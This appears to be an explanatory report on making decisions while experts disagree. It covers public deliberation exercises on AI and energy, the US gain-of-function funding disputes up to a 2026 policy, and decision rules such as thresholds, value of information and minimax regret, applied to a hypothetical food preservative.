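In November 2025 the Stanford laboratory ran a forum on AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. It involved Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash, and 503 people from the United States and India. Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones, though less so if a user had to approve the final step. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports much the same findings. In these accounts, neither Stanford nor Meta says who paid for the forum or names a product or rule that changed because of it.

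In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI system. Participants did this online, without the briefings and expert questioning of a deliberative poll. The exercise had a small but definite effect. Anthropic later added a principle about respecting disability rights to the document that guides Claude's training, and credited the exercise for it.

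In 2019 Britain's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office, helped to commission two citizens' juries on AI, each with 18 people. They considered whether it was more important for an AI system to be as accurate as possible or for its decisions to be explainable. Jurors generally preferred accuracy for medical uses such as diagnosing strokes, and gave more weight to explanations in recruitment and criminal justice. The regulator drew on their views in its 2020 guidance on explaining AI decisions.

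These exercises were mostly about how people want AI to behave, but an event at Harvard in March 2026 was about how dangerous it is. Nate Soares, who argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, gave a talk and then took questions and counterarguments from a moderator, Greg Kestin. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe rose from about 50 to about 70 per cent. The average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, because most people did not change their answer.

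Although the audience was surveyed before and after a discussion, this was not a deliberative poll. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, 93 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll. There was also only one expert speaker. Nine of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limitations. The results show that Soares persuaded newcomers, but they are not evidence that 70 per cent is a better estimate than 50.

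### What a panel of citizens can settle

In Texas, how much customers cared about cheap, clean or reliable power changed little over the weekend, but their choice of energy source changed a great deal. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that participants in South Korea hardly changed how much weight they gave to safety, cost or the environment during the final meeting, yet more than a hundred of them made up their minds. So people in both countries seem to have changed their conclusions mainly because they had learned or come to believe something new about the options.

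That is fine when the facts are available and people just haven't heard them, but it is a serious problem when the experts disagree about those facts. Three hundred citizens can't discover over a weekend whether the preservative has a safe threshold. If the agency asked them, it would mostly learn which toxicologist was better at answering questions. The participants in Japan's poll became better informed, but *Nuclear Energy Policy and the National Deliberative Poll* reports that they could not find any authority they trusted on important points, even among nuclear specialists.

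Citizens can decide how much risk is acceptable and who should have to prove what. Fishkin asks whose values technocrats would use if they made such decisions alone. To keep these matters apart from the scientific dispute, the food agency could ask participants what it should do under several different assumptions about the science. Suppose 300 people gave these answers:

| Assumption | Would approve the preservative |
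|---|---|
| A new study shows that it is harmless in bread | 85% |
| A new study shows an added cancer risk of 1 in 8,000 | 20% |
| Experts still disagree, and no new study will be ready for two years | 35% |

While the experts disagree, 65 per cent of these people would refuse approval, but most of them would accept the bread once the company had proved it safe. The agency could refuse approval for now and tell the company what evidence would change the decision. It would also know that no study would end all opposition, because 15 per cent would refuse even a harmless preservative. Zeynep Pamuk's citizen science court would not separate this 15 per cent from the people who would refuse only until the bread was proved safe.

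The method depends on participants being willing to accept an assumption for the sake of argument. A participant who thinks the company is lying may refuse to imagine a trustworthy study. It would help if the two groups of toxicologists first agreed on a list of what they accept and what they dispute, as in a science court, and the agency used that list as the briefing.

An ordinary survey might measure people's values for much less money if those values are as stable as they looked in Texas and South Korea, but people often have no opinion about a trade-off until they encounter it. In most of the Texas polls, the typical customer would have paid nothing for energy efficiency before the meeting and was willing to pay something afterwards.

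### Framing, briefings and sponsors

The sponsor usually writes the options. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) objects that participants can choose only from a restricted list, and that the result is the opinion of a hypothetical public that has studied the issue. In South Korea, the main question was whether to finish two reactors on which the country had already spent a large sum, so someone who would not have started them could reasonably vote to finish them. The poll would have been misleading without the further question about nuclear power in the long run.

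A biased set of options does not always produce the result the sponsor wants. Japanese campaigners suspected that officials had designed the three scenarios to make 15 per cent look like a sensible compromise. Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *With the public desiring an end to nuclear energy* (2012) also criticised official calculations that electricity prices might double without nuclear power, but participants still moved towards zero.

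Briefings are harder to make fair, particularly if one side has more money and better data. In South Korea, experts checked the figures in each side's chapter but not the other arguments. *President Moon gives up on nuclear phase-out* (2017), written from the anti-nuclear side, complains that campaigners had to compete with an industry with more than 40 years of experience. Other critics thought that the government had favoured the campaigners by stopping construction before the poll. Complaints from both sides make deliberate bias less likely, though they don't prove that the process was fair. For the preservative, the agency could pay independent toxicologists to help the consumer groups, and give both sides the company's data.

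Some critics of the Texas polls suspected that charismatic speakers or peer pressure had swayed the participants. Lehr and colleagues reply that the general pattern of results was the same in all eight polls, although the speakers changed. The South Korean participants complained that their groups of nine or ten had only an hour for each discussion and spent much of it agreeing on a question for the experts.

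Finally, a sponsor can ignore the result. GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised* reports that researchers who evaluated GM Nation? thought the government's behaviour at the time might partly explain why so many people doubted that the debate would affect policy. Moon avoided this problem by committing himself in advance. But a few hundred unelected people should not be able to bind a government indefinitely, and White notes that most scholars of public participation accept that elected representatives come first. A more modest commitment would be for the agency to publish a written reply explaining any departure from the participants' answers.

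South Korea's process took about three months. Japan's organisers had about five weeks after the government announced its programme, and White thinks the lack of preparation harmed the poll. At South Korea's pace, the food agency could finish a poll by 30 June if it started in March, but the cost would be hard to justify for a single preservative. It would make more sense to hold one poll on how much proof to demand for food additives in general and apply the answer whenever toxicologists disagree.

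## Gain-of-function research: fifteen years of decisions under dispute

American officials have tried one procedure after another to resolve a dispute over whether the government should pay for experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous. Since 2011 they have consulted an expert board, paused funding, held public symposia, commissioned a risk study and rewritten the review rules several times. In July 2026 they banned federal funding for the most dangerous experiments, but experts disagree about which experiments the ban covers.

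Gain-of-function research alters an infectious agent or toxin so that it causes more disease, spreads more easily or infects new hosts. Scientists do this to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines and other defences, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Biologists also use the phrase for any change that gives an organism a new or stronger property, including changes unrelated to pandemics. Epstein thinks this ambiguity complicated American policy for a decade (*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, 2025).

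### Two papers on bird flu

In late 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on research that others could misuse, considered two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, had altered it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people.

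The board had no legal power over publication, but it advised *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that could help someone misuse the work. In March 2012 it examined revised versions and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to publish one paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the other, Fouchier's. Because the texts had changed, the reversal does not prove that members had changed their minds about the danger.

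By then the experiments were over, so the board could advise only on who should read about them. According to Epstein, the controversy revealed that the United States had no general policy on creating such pathogens or publishing the results. Exposing that gap was probably the board's most useful contribution. Soon afterwards, the government required extra review of federally funded work that involved any of 15 dangerous agents and might produce any of seven worrying effects.

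Meanwhile, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues had agreed to pause this kind of H5N1 research for 60 days. They extended the pause to a year and then ended it themselves. In February 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set seven conditions for funding similar experiments, and gave the final review to officials above the agency that wanted to pay for them. One condition was that the virus could also arise naturally. Epstein considers this the most important condition, because a virus that would never exist outside a laboratory poses a danger only if somebody makes it.

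### The 2014 pause

In 2014 federal laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax bacteria by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a milder flu strain with H5N1. These incidents made a serious accident easier to imagine, although none of them involved an enhanced pathogen.

Two groups of scientists responded with rival statements. The Cambridge Working Group wanted researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there had been a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks and benefits and a comparison with safer alternatives. Scientists for Science, whose members included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such research was essential and that laboratories could do it safely. They added that its results are often unexpected, so "risk-benefit analyses are difficult to assess accurately". The groups therefore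 disagreed about what a risk-benefit assessment would show and whether one could settle the matter.

On 17 October 2014 the White House paused new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Agencies could exempt work that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. The pause would last until the government adopted a new policy. To inform that policy, the National Academies would hold two international symposia, the contractor Gryphon Scientific would analyse the risks and benefits, and the biosecurity board would make recommendations.

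### One in a thousand or one in 33 billion

Two months into the pause, *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) gave an illustrative estimate of the danger. Staff in American high-containment laboratories handling the most closely regulated pathogens and toxins had caught four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year. In simple models, a worker infected with a transmissible flu virus had a 5 to 60 per cent chance of starting an uncontrolled outbreak. Multiplying these figures gave a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 that a year's work in one laboratory would cause a pandemic.

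They assumed that a pandemic would infect 24 to 38 per cent of the world's 7 billion people and kill 1 to 60 per cent of those infected, which gives 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. (They first published lower totals, which they later corrected.) On average, each laboratory-year would cause between about 1,700 and 1.6 million deaths.

Lipsitch and Inglesby invited others to challenge these numbers. They acknowledged that flu laboratories often take extra precautions and that a virus that spreads between ferrets might not spread between people. But they noted that laboratories in some other countries have laxer standards.

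Fouchier took up the invitation six weeks later in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). He argued that the estimate ignored the precautions at his laboratory at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. After adjusting for them, he concluded that an infection there would spread to others less than once in 33 billion years. He called this risk negligible, pointing out that the Earth is only about 5 billion years old.

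If both sides use the same starting figure for the chance of spread, their results differ by a factor of about 40 million. The table breaks down this difference for a laboratory with ten staff, like Fouchier's. The replies are from Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015).

| Fouchier's assumption | Divides the risk by | Reply |
|---|---|---|
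| Only viral infections count, and the American data contain none | 4 | Zero cases in so few laboratory-years is compatible with a rate of about 0.15 per cent |
| The risk depends on how many people have access | 3.4 | People with access differ greatly in how long they spend in the laboratory |
| Airtight cabinets and well-trained staff prevent infections | 10 | The number is "arbitrary" |
| Vaccination protects staff | 3 | The original data already include many vaccinated workers |
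| Antiviral drugs protect staff after an exposure | 5 | The original data already reflect prompt treatment, and the drugs may not work on a new strain |
| Vaccinated and treated staff shed less virus | 100 | Between 5 and 8 is more likely, if someone notices the infection in time |
| Quarantine keeps infected staff away from others | 100 | No data support this, and some past infections spread before anyone noticed |
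| The virus has adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | This contradicts the original reason for the research |

Fouchier admitted that nobody knew how much the cabinets and training helped, and called his factor of 10 conservative. But the two factors of 100, for virus shedding and quarantine, matter far more because together they lower the estimate 10,000-fold. Both depend largely on someone noticing the infection. If one infection in ten went unnoticed and neither measure worked in those cases, the two together would reduce the average risk only about tenfold. Multiplying the factors is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, but a single unnoticed infection could defeat several at once.

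A laboratory's precautions also do not help if somebody carries the virus out. In three accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff moved dangerous material out of containment because they thought it was harmless or contained only a milder virus. Fouchier's cabinets and vaccines would not have protected the people who received it. An estimate of once in 33 billion years can be right only if mistakes of this sort almost never happen.

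The higher estimate is crude too. It is based on infections in many kinds of laboratory, and none of those infections was caused by a virus. Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted that a risk assessment should give Fouchier's laboratory some credit for its extra precautions, and left the amount to impartial assessors. The risk there was probably lower than their average, but the evidence does not justify dividing that average by 40 million. Averaging the two estimates would not help either, because the average of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 33 billion is about half of the larger number.

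### Do ferrets predict what happens in people?

The last row of the table matters more than a factor of 2 normally would, because it affects both the risk of the experiment and its usefulness. If viruses spread between people much as they do between ferrets, an altered virus that spreads between ferrets might cause a pandemic, and studying it might help officials recognise a similar virus in nature. If they don't, the experiment is safer but less useful for this purpose.

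Fouchier thought the virus would probably spread less well in people, but still considered the ferret experiments valuable for understanding how flu travels through the air. He also argued that natural flu pandemics arrive about every 30 years, so the next one is much more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. If the research helped officials prepare even slightly better for a natural pandemic, it could save many lives.

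Lipsitch and Inglesby supposed that only a quarter of the altered strains were dangerous to people. The risk would then be a quarter of their original estimate, a level they still considered exceptionally high. But health officials who used the experiments to identify threatening viruses would be wrong three times out of four. The CDC had already sent teams to Cambodia after finding mutations there that the ferret studies had identified, and nobody knew whether this had improved its decisions. The flu strain that caused the 2009 pandemic lacked one of the best-known warning mutations, so a search for that mutation could have drawn attention away from the strain.

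They also argued that officials should compare the benefits with what the same money could achieve in safer flu research. Fouchier's side could cite unexpected discoveries, but other experiments produce those too.

The dispute depends largely on whether a virus's spread among ferrets predicts its spread among people, because the answer would change estimates of both the risks and the benefits of the research. No experiment can settle this directly, since exposing people to the altered virus would be unethical.

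### Why the commissioned study did not settle it

Gryphon delivered its analysis of more than 1,000 pages in April 2016. It mainly compared altered strains with natural ones, because there was too little evidence on how often laboratory workers make mistakes to estimate the absolute risk confidently. The comparison could show which alterations would add most to the danger, but not whether a given laboratory was likely to cause a pandemic once in a thousand years or once in 33 billion.

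The study still helped the biosecurity board to recommend extra scrutiny in May 2016 for a narrow class of experiments, which the board called "gain-of-function research of concern", rather than for all gain-of-function research. Officials could agree that some experiments deserved more attention without agreeing on a death toll.

A better study of accidents might have narrowed the disagreement, but nobody had made the two sides say beforehand which accident rate would change their minds. Even if they had agreed on the rate, they would still have argued about the benefits of the research. In 2023 the editorial *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern (GOFROC)* described the controversy over the bird flu experiments as "never resolved".

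The exchange between Fouchier and his critics took six weeks and cost very little. It revealed the assumptions behind the gap more clearly than the rival groups' statements had. But it had no referee who could make both sides agree on a list of disputed numbers and ask Gryphon to investigate those in particular.

### Reviewing experiments before funding them

HHS ended the pause in December 2017, after more than three years. Under the new framework, a panel from across the department reviewed proposals that might create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. A potential pandemic pathogen had to be "likely highly transmissible" and "likely highly virulent" in humans, according to the definition quoted in *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. It counted as enhanced only if someone had made it more transmissible or virulent, so the term excluded anything found in nature.

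Reviewing a proposal before work starts is clearly better than arguing about a finished paper. Klotz and Koblentz thought the framework's principles were reasonable but wanted a stronger review process. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) asked the government to publish each review in advance and have a senior official sign every approval.

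The panel could review only what the funding agency sent it. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, reports that the panel saw a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged. It never reviewed coronavirus experiments in Wuhan supported by American grants, although he thinks it should have. The agency may have referred few projects because few were dangerous, or because it did not recognise the dangerous ones. Too little of the process was public for outsiders to tell which.

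The Covid-19 pandemic made these questions more urgent. Some people suspected the virus had come from a laboratory, while others thought the evidence pointed to wild or farmed animals. In May 2024 the Biden administration announced a broader policy that merged the rules on potential pandemic pathogens with those on other research that people could misuse. The policy would require special review for more studies but was narrower than a 2023 proposal, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

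Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus. He found it clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would not receive detailed information about the risky projects. Epstein objected that the policy dropped the condition that an enhanced pathogen should also be able to arise naturally. Funding agencies would still decide which experiments went to the department for closer scrutiny.

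### The 2025 order and the missed deadline

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had spent months preparing for it. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that told the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The order also called for agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, but the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health noted that several experts thought its wording was so vague that it could stop useful, low-risk studies.

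The first attempt to apply the order seemed to confirm their fears. In July 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, suspended 40 projects. About half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. Some of the others studied antibodies and did not use pathogens directly.

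Opponents of gain-of-function research were unhappy too. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright complained that the list left out dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu, and accused NIH's virology staff of failing to report them. He inferred this from the list and offered no direct evidence of what the staff had done. People who wanted more restrictions and people who wanted fewer agreed that NIH had suspended the wrong projects.

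The White House missed its deadline of 2 September 2025. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the drafts until August, told Britschgi there was no practical reason for the delay. In the discussions he knew about, officials had mostly argued over how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds.

### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

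The United States Government (2026) released its new policy, dated 20 July, on 28 July, almost 11 months late. Earlier rules had relied heavily on lists of pathogens. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the new policy is based instead on the possible consequences of the research.

The policy bans federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, if the work "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making a biological agent more transmissible, making it resistant to treatment and recreating an extinct one. A separate category, "potential" dangerous research, covers work that "could potentially result in" one of these outcomes and have similar consequences. Agencies may fund such work after an independent body checks that the ban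 does not cover it.

Much therefore depends on the difference between a substantial risk and a potential one. The policy defines potential as a "non-trivial likelihood" in the general opinion of relevant experts, and excludes outcomes that they consider possible but highly unlikely. It doesn't give a number for any of these terms. If experts put the chance of an experiment producing a more transmissible virus at 5 per cent, one reviewer might call that substantial because the virus could kill millions. Another might call it only non-trivial and allow the experiment with precautions.

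Researchers make the first judgement. Before applying for federal money, they must state in writing whether their project meets either definition. If they think it might, they work with a committee at their institution to prepare an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. If an agency wants to fund the project, the researchers and the committee add a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks.

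The independent review body then makes a recommendation to the funding agency, if practicable within 90 days of receiving the papers. It can act within 30 days in urgent cases. Its members must come from fields ranging from microbiology to law enforcement, and the government must publish their names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. The body must also report its recommendations publicly each year, leaving out sensitive information. The agency still makes the final decision, but it can no longer approve potentially dangerous research without an outside review.

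Each year, the body may also audit up to 25 per cent of negative attestations, which are researchers' statements that their projects do not meet the definitions. These audits address the main weakness of the 2017 framework, under which nobody routinely looked at the projects that agencies chose not to refer. But there is no minimum, so the body could audit none.

Researchers who break the rules risk losing their current federal funding and becoming ineligible for new life sciences grants for up to five years. The same penalties can apply if they fail to recognise and report dangerous research they did not anticipate. A scientist may lose a few months by reporting a harmless project but could lose a career by overlooking a dangerous result, so some will report too much and others will choose a different subject.

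The agencies had 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days to issue guidance, though another passage of the policy allows 180 days for guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the projects it had already flagged on hold until both were in place.

The ban does not cover privately funded experiments, but institutions that receive federal life sciences money must report any that meet the definitions. Purely computational work is also exempt unless it involves a foreign country or organisation of concern. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that a group of officials will monitor research that combines biology with artificial intelligence.

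### Supporters and critics

The policy's most prominent defender is NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. He argued in a *Wall Street Journal* article that some research is too risky to pursue, and that funders would no longer judge their own work. Critics had complained about that practice since at least 2017.

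Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training "rather than taking the risk of prohibiting research" on illness. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thought the policy was meant to "put a chill" on all infectious disease research, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). She also pointed out that researchers do experiments because they cannot always predict the results, so it is hard to promise those results in advance.

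Lipsitch, who had campaigned for tighter controls since 2014, told *Science* that the "error bars" for how officials might apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". His campaigning makes it harder to dismiss these doubts as a defence of his own field.

### From how risky to which projects

The 2026 policy establishes that a government may decide some experiments are not worth doing even if their defenders could turn out to be right about the risk. Its ban covers research that "seeks" to make a dangerous virus more transmissible, so reviewers need not estimate such an experiment's chance of success. The ban would almost certainly cover the 2011 bird flu experiments. Fouchier could reply that an accident once in 33 billion years is no real threat to society, but probably few reviewers would accept that argument.

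It does not settle who was right about accidents, or whether results in ferrets predict what happens in people. When an experiment's outcome is uncertain, reviewers will have to judge how likely the experiment is to produce a more dangerous pathogen and how much harm that pathogen could do. Experts who disagreed about these questions in 2015 can disagree about them again when they argue over whether a project is "potential" dangerous research or the prohibited kind.

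The dispute over benefits could return in the same way. The policy's introduction describes research whose benefits do not outweigh its risks and which nobody should do "in any circumstance". But a footnote to the definition of prohibited research tells readers to weigh the research's possible contribution to medical countermeasures against the harm. It is unclear whether a large enough benefit could take a project out of the prohibited category.

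Debating individual projects has some advantages. Reviewers can examine the laboratory, the pathogen and the precautions in one proposal, which is easier than estimating the danger of a whole field. They will also build up a record of decisions, and researchers could learn from it where the boundary lies if the annual reports give reasons as well as results.

Officials could cheaply test how vague the definition is by asking a dozen experts, including some who signed each of the 2014 statements, to sort the same 20 proposals into prohibited, potential and ordinary research. If the experts mostly agreed, the wording would be good enough to use. If they did not, officials would know which phrases to rewrite or replace with numbers before anyone lost a grant because of them.

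## Deciding while the disagreement lasts

American officials banned some pathogen experiments without settling how likely a laboratory accident was. The food agency may be in a similar position on 30 June, with a list of agreed facts, a set of estimates and two groups of toxicologists who still disagree. It can often decide anyway, because it seldom needs the exact probability of harm and mainly needs to know whether that probability is above a certain level.

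### The decision threshold

Suppose the agency can approve the preservative now or wait a year for the results of a long study. Waiting would cost €1 million in wasted bread. Approving the preservative now would cost €100 million in illness and recalls if it proved harmful. At a 1 per cent probability of harm, approval has an expected cost of €1 million, the same as waiting. That 1 per cent is the decision threshold, the probability of harm above which restricting an activity is better than allowing it.

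The optimistic toxicologists put the probability at 0.1 per cent, which gives approval an expected cost of €100,000, so they would approve. The cautious ones put it at 20 per cent, which raises the expected cost to €20 million, so they would wait. If the optimists' estimate were 2 per cent, both groups would want to wait, and the agency could ignore the remaining tenfold disagreement.

*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) recommends much the same check, called breakeven analysis, when analysts can give only a range. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should go ahead, even if nobody can say which part of the range is more likely.

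The consequences deserve as much attention as the probabilities. The gap between 0.1 and 20 per cent matters only if a harmful approval would be between 5 and 1,000 times as bad as waiting. Below that range both groups would approve, and above it both would wait. The ratio depends partly on a value judgement about how to weigh illness against cheaper bread, which a deliberative poll could inform.

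### When a test is worth running

Suppose a laboratory can run a quick test before 30 June. The test detects 90 per cent of harmful substances (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). Among 100,000 substances like the preservative, the optimists would expect 100 to be harmful. The test would flag 90 of these and 9,990 harmless ones, so a positive result would raise the optimists' estimate of the chance that the preservative is harmful to only 0.9 per cent, and they would still approve it.

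The cautious group would expect 20,000 of the 100,000 to be harmful. The test would miss 2,000 of these and clear 72,000 harmless ones, so a negative result would lower the group's estimate from 20 to 2.7 per cent, but the group would still wait. A test result could therefore raise one group's estimate ninefold or cut the other's to a seventh without changing either group's choice.

With a better test, one with 97 per cent sensitivity and 5 per cent false positives, both groups would wait after a positive result and approve after a negative one. A positive result would raise the optimists' estimate of the probability of harm to 1.9 per cent, and a negative one would lower the cautious group's estimate to 0.8 per cent. The groups would still disagree about how likely the preservative is to be harmful, since after a positive result the cautious group would put the probability at 83 per cent.

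Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to test a patient before treatment. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two limits for the probability that the patient has the disease. Below the lower limit, the doctor should withhold treatment without testing, and above the upper limit, the doctor should treat without testing. Testing is worthwhile only between the two. For the preservative, if the tests are free, the first test is useful to people whose estimates lie between about 0.11 and 8.3 per cent, and the second to people whose estimates lie between about 0.05 and 24 per cent. The estimates of both groups of toxicologists fall outside the first range and inside the second.

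The value of information is how much better the agency can expect its decision to be if it learns a given fact first. The first test is worth nothing to either group. Without the second test, the cautious group would wait, at a cost of €1 million. With it, they expect a 23.4 per cent chance of a positive result, which would lead them to wait, and a 0.6 per cent chance of approving a harmful product by mistake. Their expected cost is then €834,000, so the test is worth €166,000 to them. It is worth only about €46,000 to the optimists, who would otherwise approve the product and expect little harm.

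An official who gave the two groups equal weight would put the probability of harm at about 10 per cent and value the test at roughly €556,000, more than either group does. Without the test, the official would wait, as the cautious group would, but the official thinks the test is more likely to show that waiting is unnecessary. If the test cost €200,000, the official should buy it, even though neither group would think it worth the money. An agency therefore shouldn't leave the choice of research entirely to the experts who disagree.

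Running the weaker test twice might also work. Two positive results would raise the optimists' estimate to 7.5 per cent, two negative results would lower the cautious group's to 0.3 per cent, and a split result would leave both estimates unchanged. These figures assume that the errors are independent. They would not be independent if something about the preservative made the test give wrong results. With either approach, both groups should accept the error rates before testing.

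The biggest drawback of a test is often the time it takes. Devito, Harrill and colleagues (2024), in *EPA Value of Information Report*, compared two ways of setting a safe daily dose for a chemical that nobody has tested. The traditional way uses a two-year rodent study and can take several years. The other uses a five-day animal study that measures changes in gene activity, and takes less than a year once the chemical is in the laboratory. EPA presumed the faster method to be less certain, but according to its *Value of Information (VOI) Case Study on ETAP*, that method was still preferable in most scenarios because people benefit from an earlier decision. EPA was evaluating its own new method, so outsiders might want to check the assumptions. Still, a quick, rough study can be more useful than a slow, accurate one if people are exposed to the chemical while they wait for a result.

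### Choosing without an agreed probability

If no affordable test would settle the disagreement, the official needs a rule for choosing between approval and delay. The obvious rule is to minimise expected loss, which requires a single probability and therefore a weight for each group of experts. Structured expert judgement can supply the weights if the experts have a record on similar questions. Without such a record, weighting the groups equally, as many people would, is open to Sunstein's objection that it is "essentially arbitrary" to treat unknown probabilities as equal. He is writing about Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them.

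A second rule, minimax regret, uses no weights. Regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the best result the official could have achieved by knowing the truth. If the cautious group's 20 per cent is right, approval has an expected cost of €20 million and waiting costs €1 million, so the regret from approving is €19 million. If the optimists are right, waiting still costs €1 million but approval has an expected cost of only €100,000, so the regret from waiting is €0.9 million. The official picks the option whose largest regret is smaller, which here is waiting. The economist Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, favours this rule when nobody can credibly put probabilities on the possibilities, because a choice with a small maximum regret is close to the best one whatever the truth is.

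The strictest form of precaution is to choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Economists call this maximin because it maximises the minimum result. Here, the worst case for approval is that the cautious group is right.

All these rules recommend waiting when a year's delay costs €1 million, unless the official trusts the optimists far more than their opponents. They recommend different choices if the preservative is more useful. The table compares the cost or regret of the chosen option with that of the other option, in millions of euros.

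| Rule | Delay costs €1 million | Delay costs €15 million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, groups weighted equally | Wait (1 against 10.05) | Approve (10.05 against 15) |
| Expected loss, 98% weight on the optimists | Approve (0.5 against 1) | Approve (0.5 against 15) |
| Minimax regret | Wait (0.9 against 19) | Approve (5 against 14.9) |
| Worst case | Wait (1 against 20) | Wait (15 against 20) |

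Minimax regret gives the same answers as equal weighting in this table because, with two options and costs that rise in proportion to the probability, the rule is always equivalent to putting half the weight on the highest estimate and half on the lowest. Officials who adopt it to avoid choosing weights are therefore still choosing them in effect.

Both minimax regret and the worst-case rule also give a lot of power to whoever holds the most extreme view. One more toxicologist who put the probability of harm at 60 per cent could change the answer in the second column, even if nobody else took the estimate seriously. An agency therefore has to decide which estimates are credible before it uses either rule, and manufactured controversies show that it can get this decision badly wrong.

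### Does precaution forbid everything?

Few governments apply a rule as strict as the worst-case rule. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) allows officials to act before scientists can fully determine a risk, but only after an evaluation has identified a potential danger. Officials may also decide not to act. Any measures should be proportionate and consistent with earlier ones. Officials should consider the views of a credible minority of scientists, compare the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and review the measures as the science develops.

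The main dispute is over a stronger version, in which the government presumes that a seriously threatening activity needs regulation until its proponent shows otherwise. Sunstein (2003) objected that this principle is "literally paralyzing", because restrictions create risks too. If the agency refuses the preservative, some people will eat mouldy bread, and bakers may switch to a less closely studied additive. A principle that forbids every serious risk would therefore forbid the agency both to approve the preservative and to refuse it.

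Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that shifting the burden of proof does not mean eliminating all risk. The law can let a company win approval by showing that a product's benefits outweigh its dangers, and American drug regulation has worked this way for decades. Sachs concedes that the strong precautionary principle is not suitable for every risk.

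The philosopher Daniel Steel has a different reply, described in a review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He would require that any version of the principle used to justify a precaution not also count against it. Officials could not, for example, use a rule against possible catastrophes to support a ban that might itself cause one. He would also require them to prefer the cheaper of two adequate precautions. The reviewer objects that Steel never says clearly what counts as a catastrophe, and officials could hardly apply the first requirement without knowing that.

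The review also warns about counting the same harm more than once. If cautious scientists lean towards finding a danger and officials then apply a cautious rule to the finding, the product is penalized twice without anyone having chosen that. For the preservative, the toxicologists should give the probability they actually believe, and the agency should add any extra caution openly when it sets the threshold.

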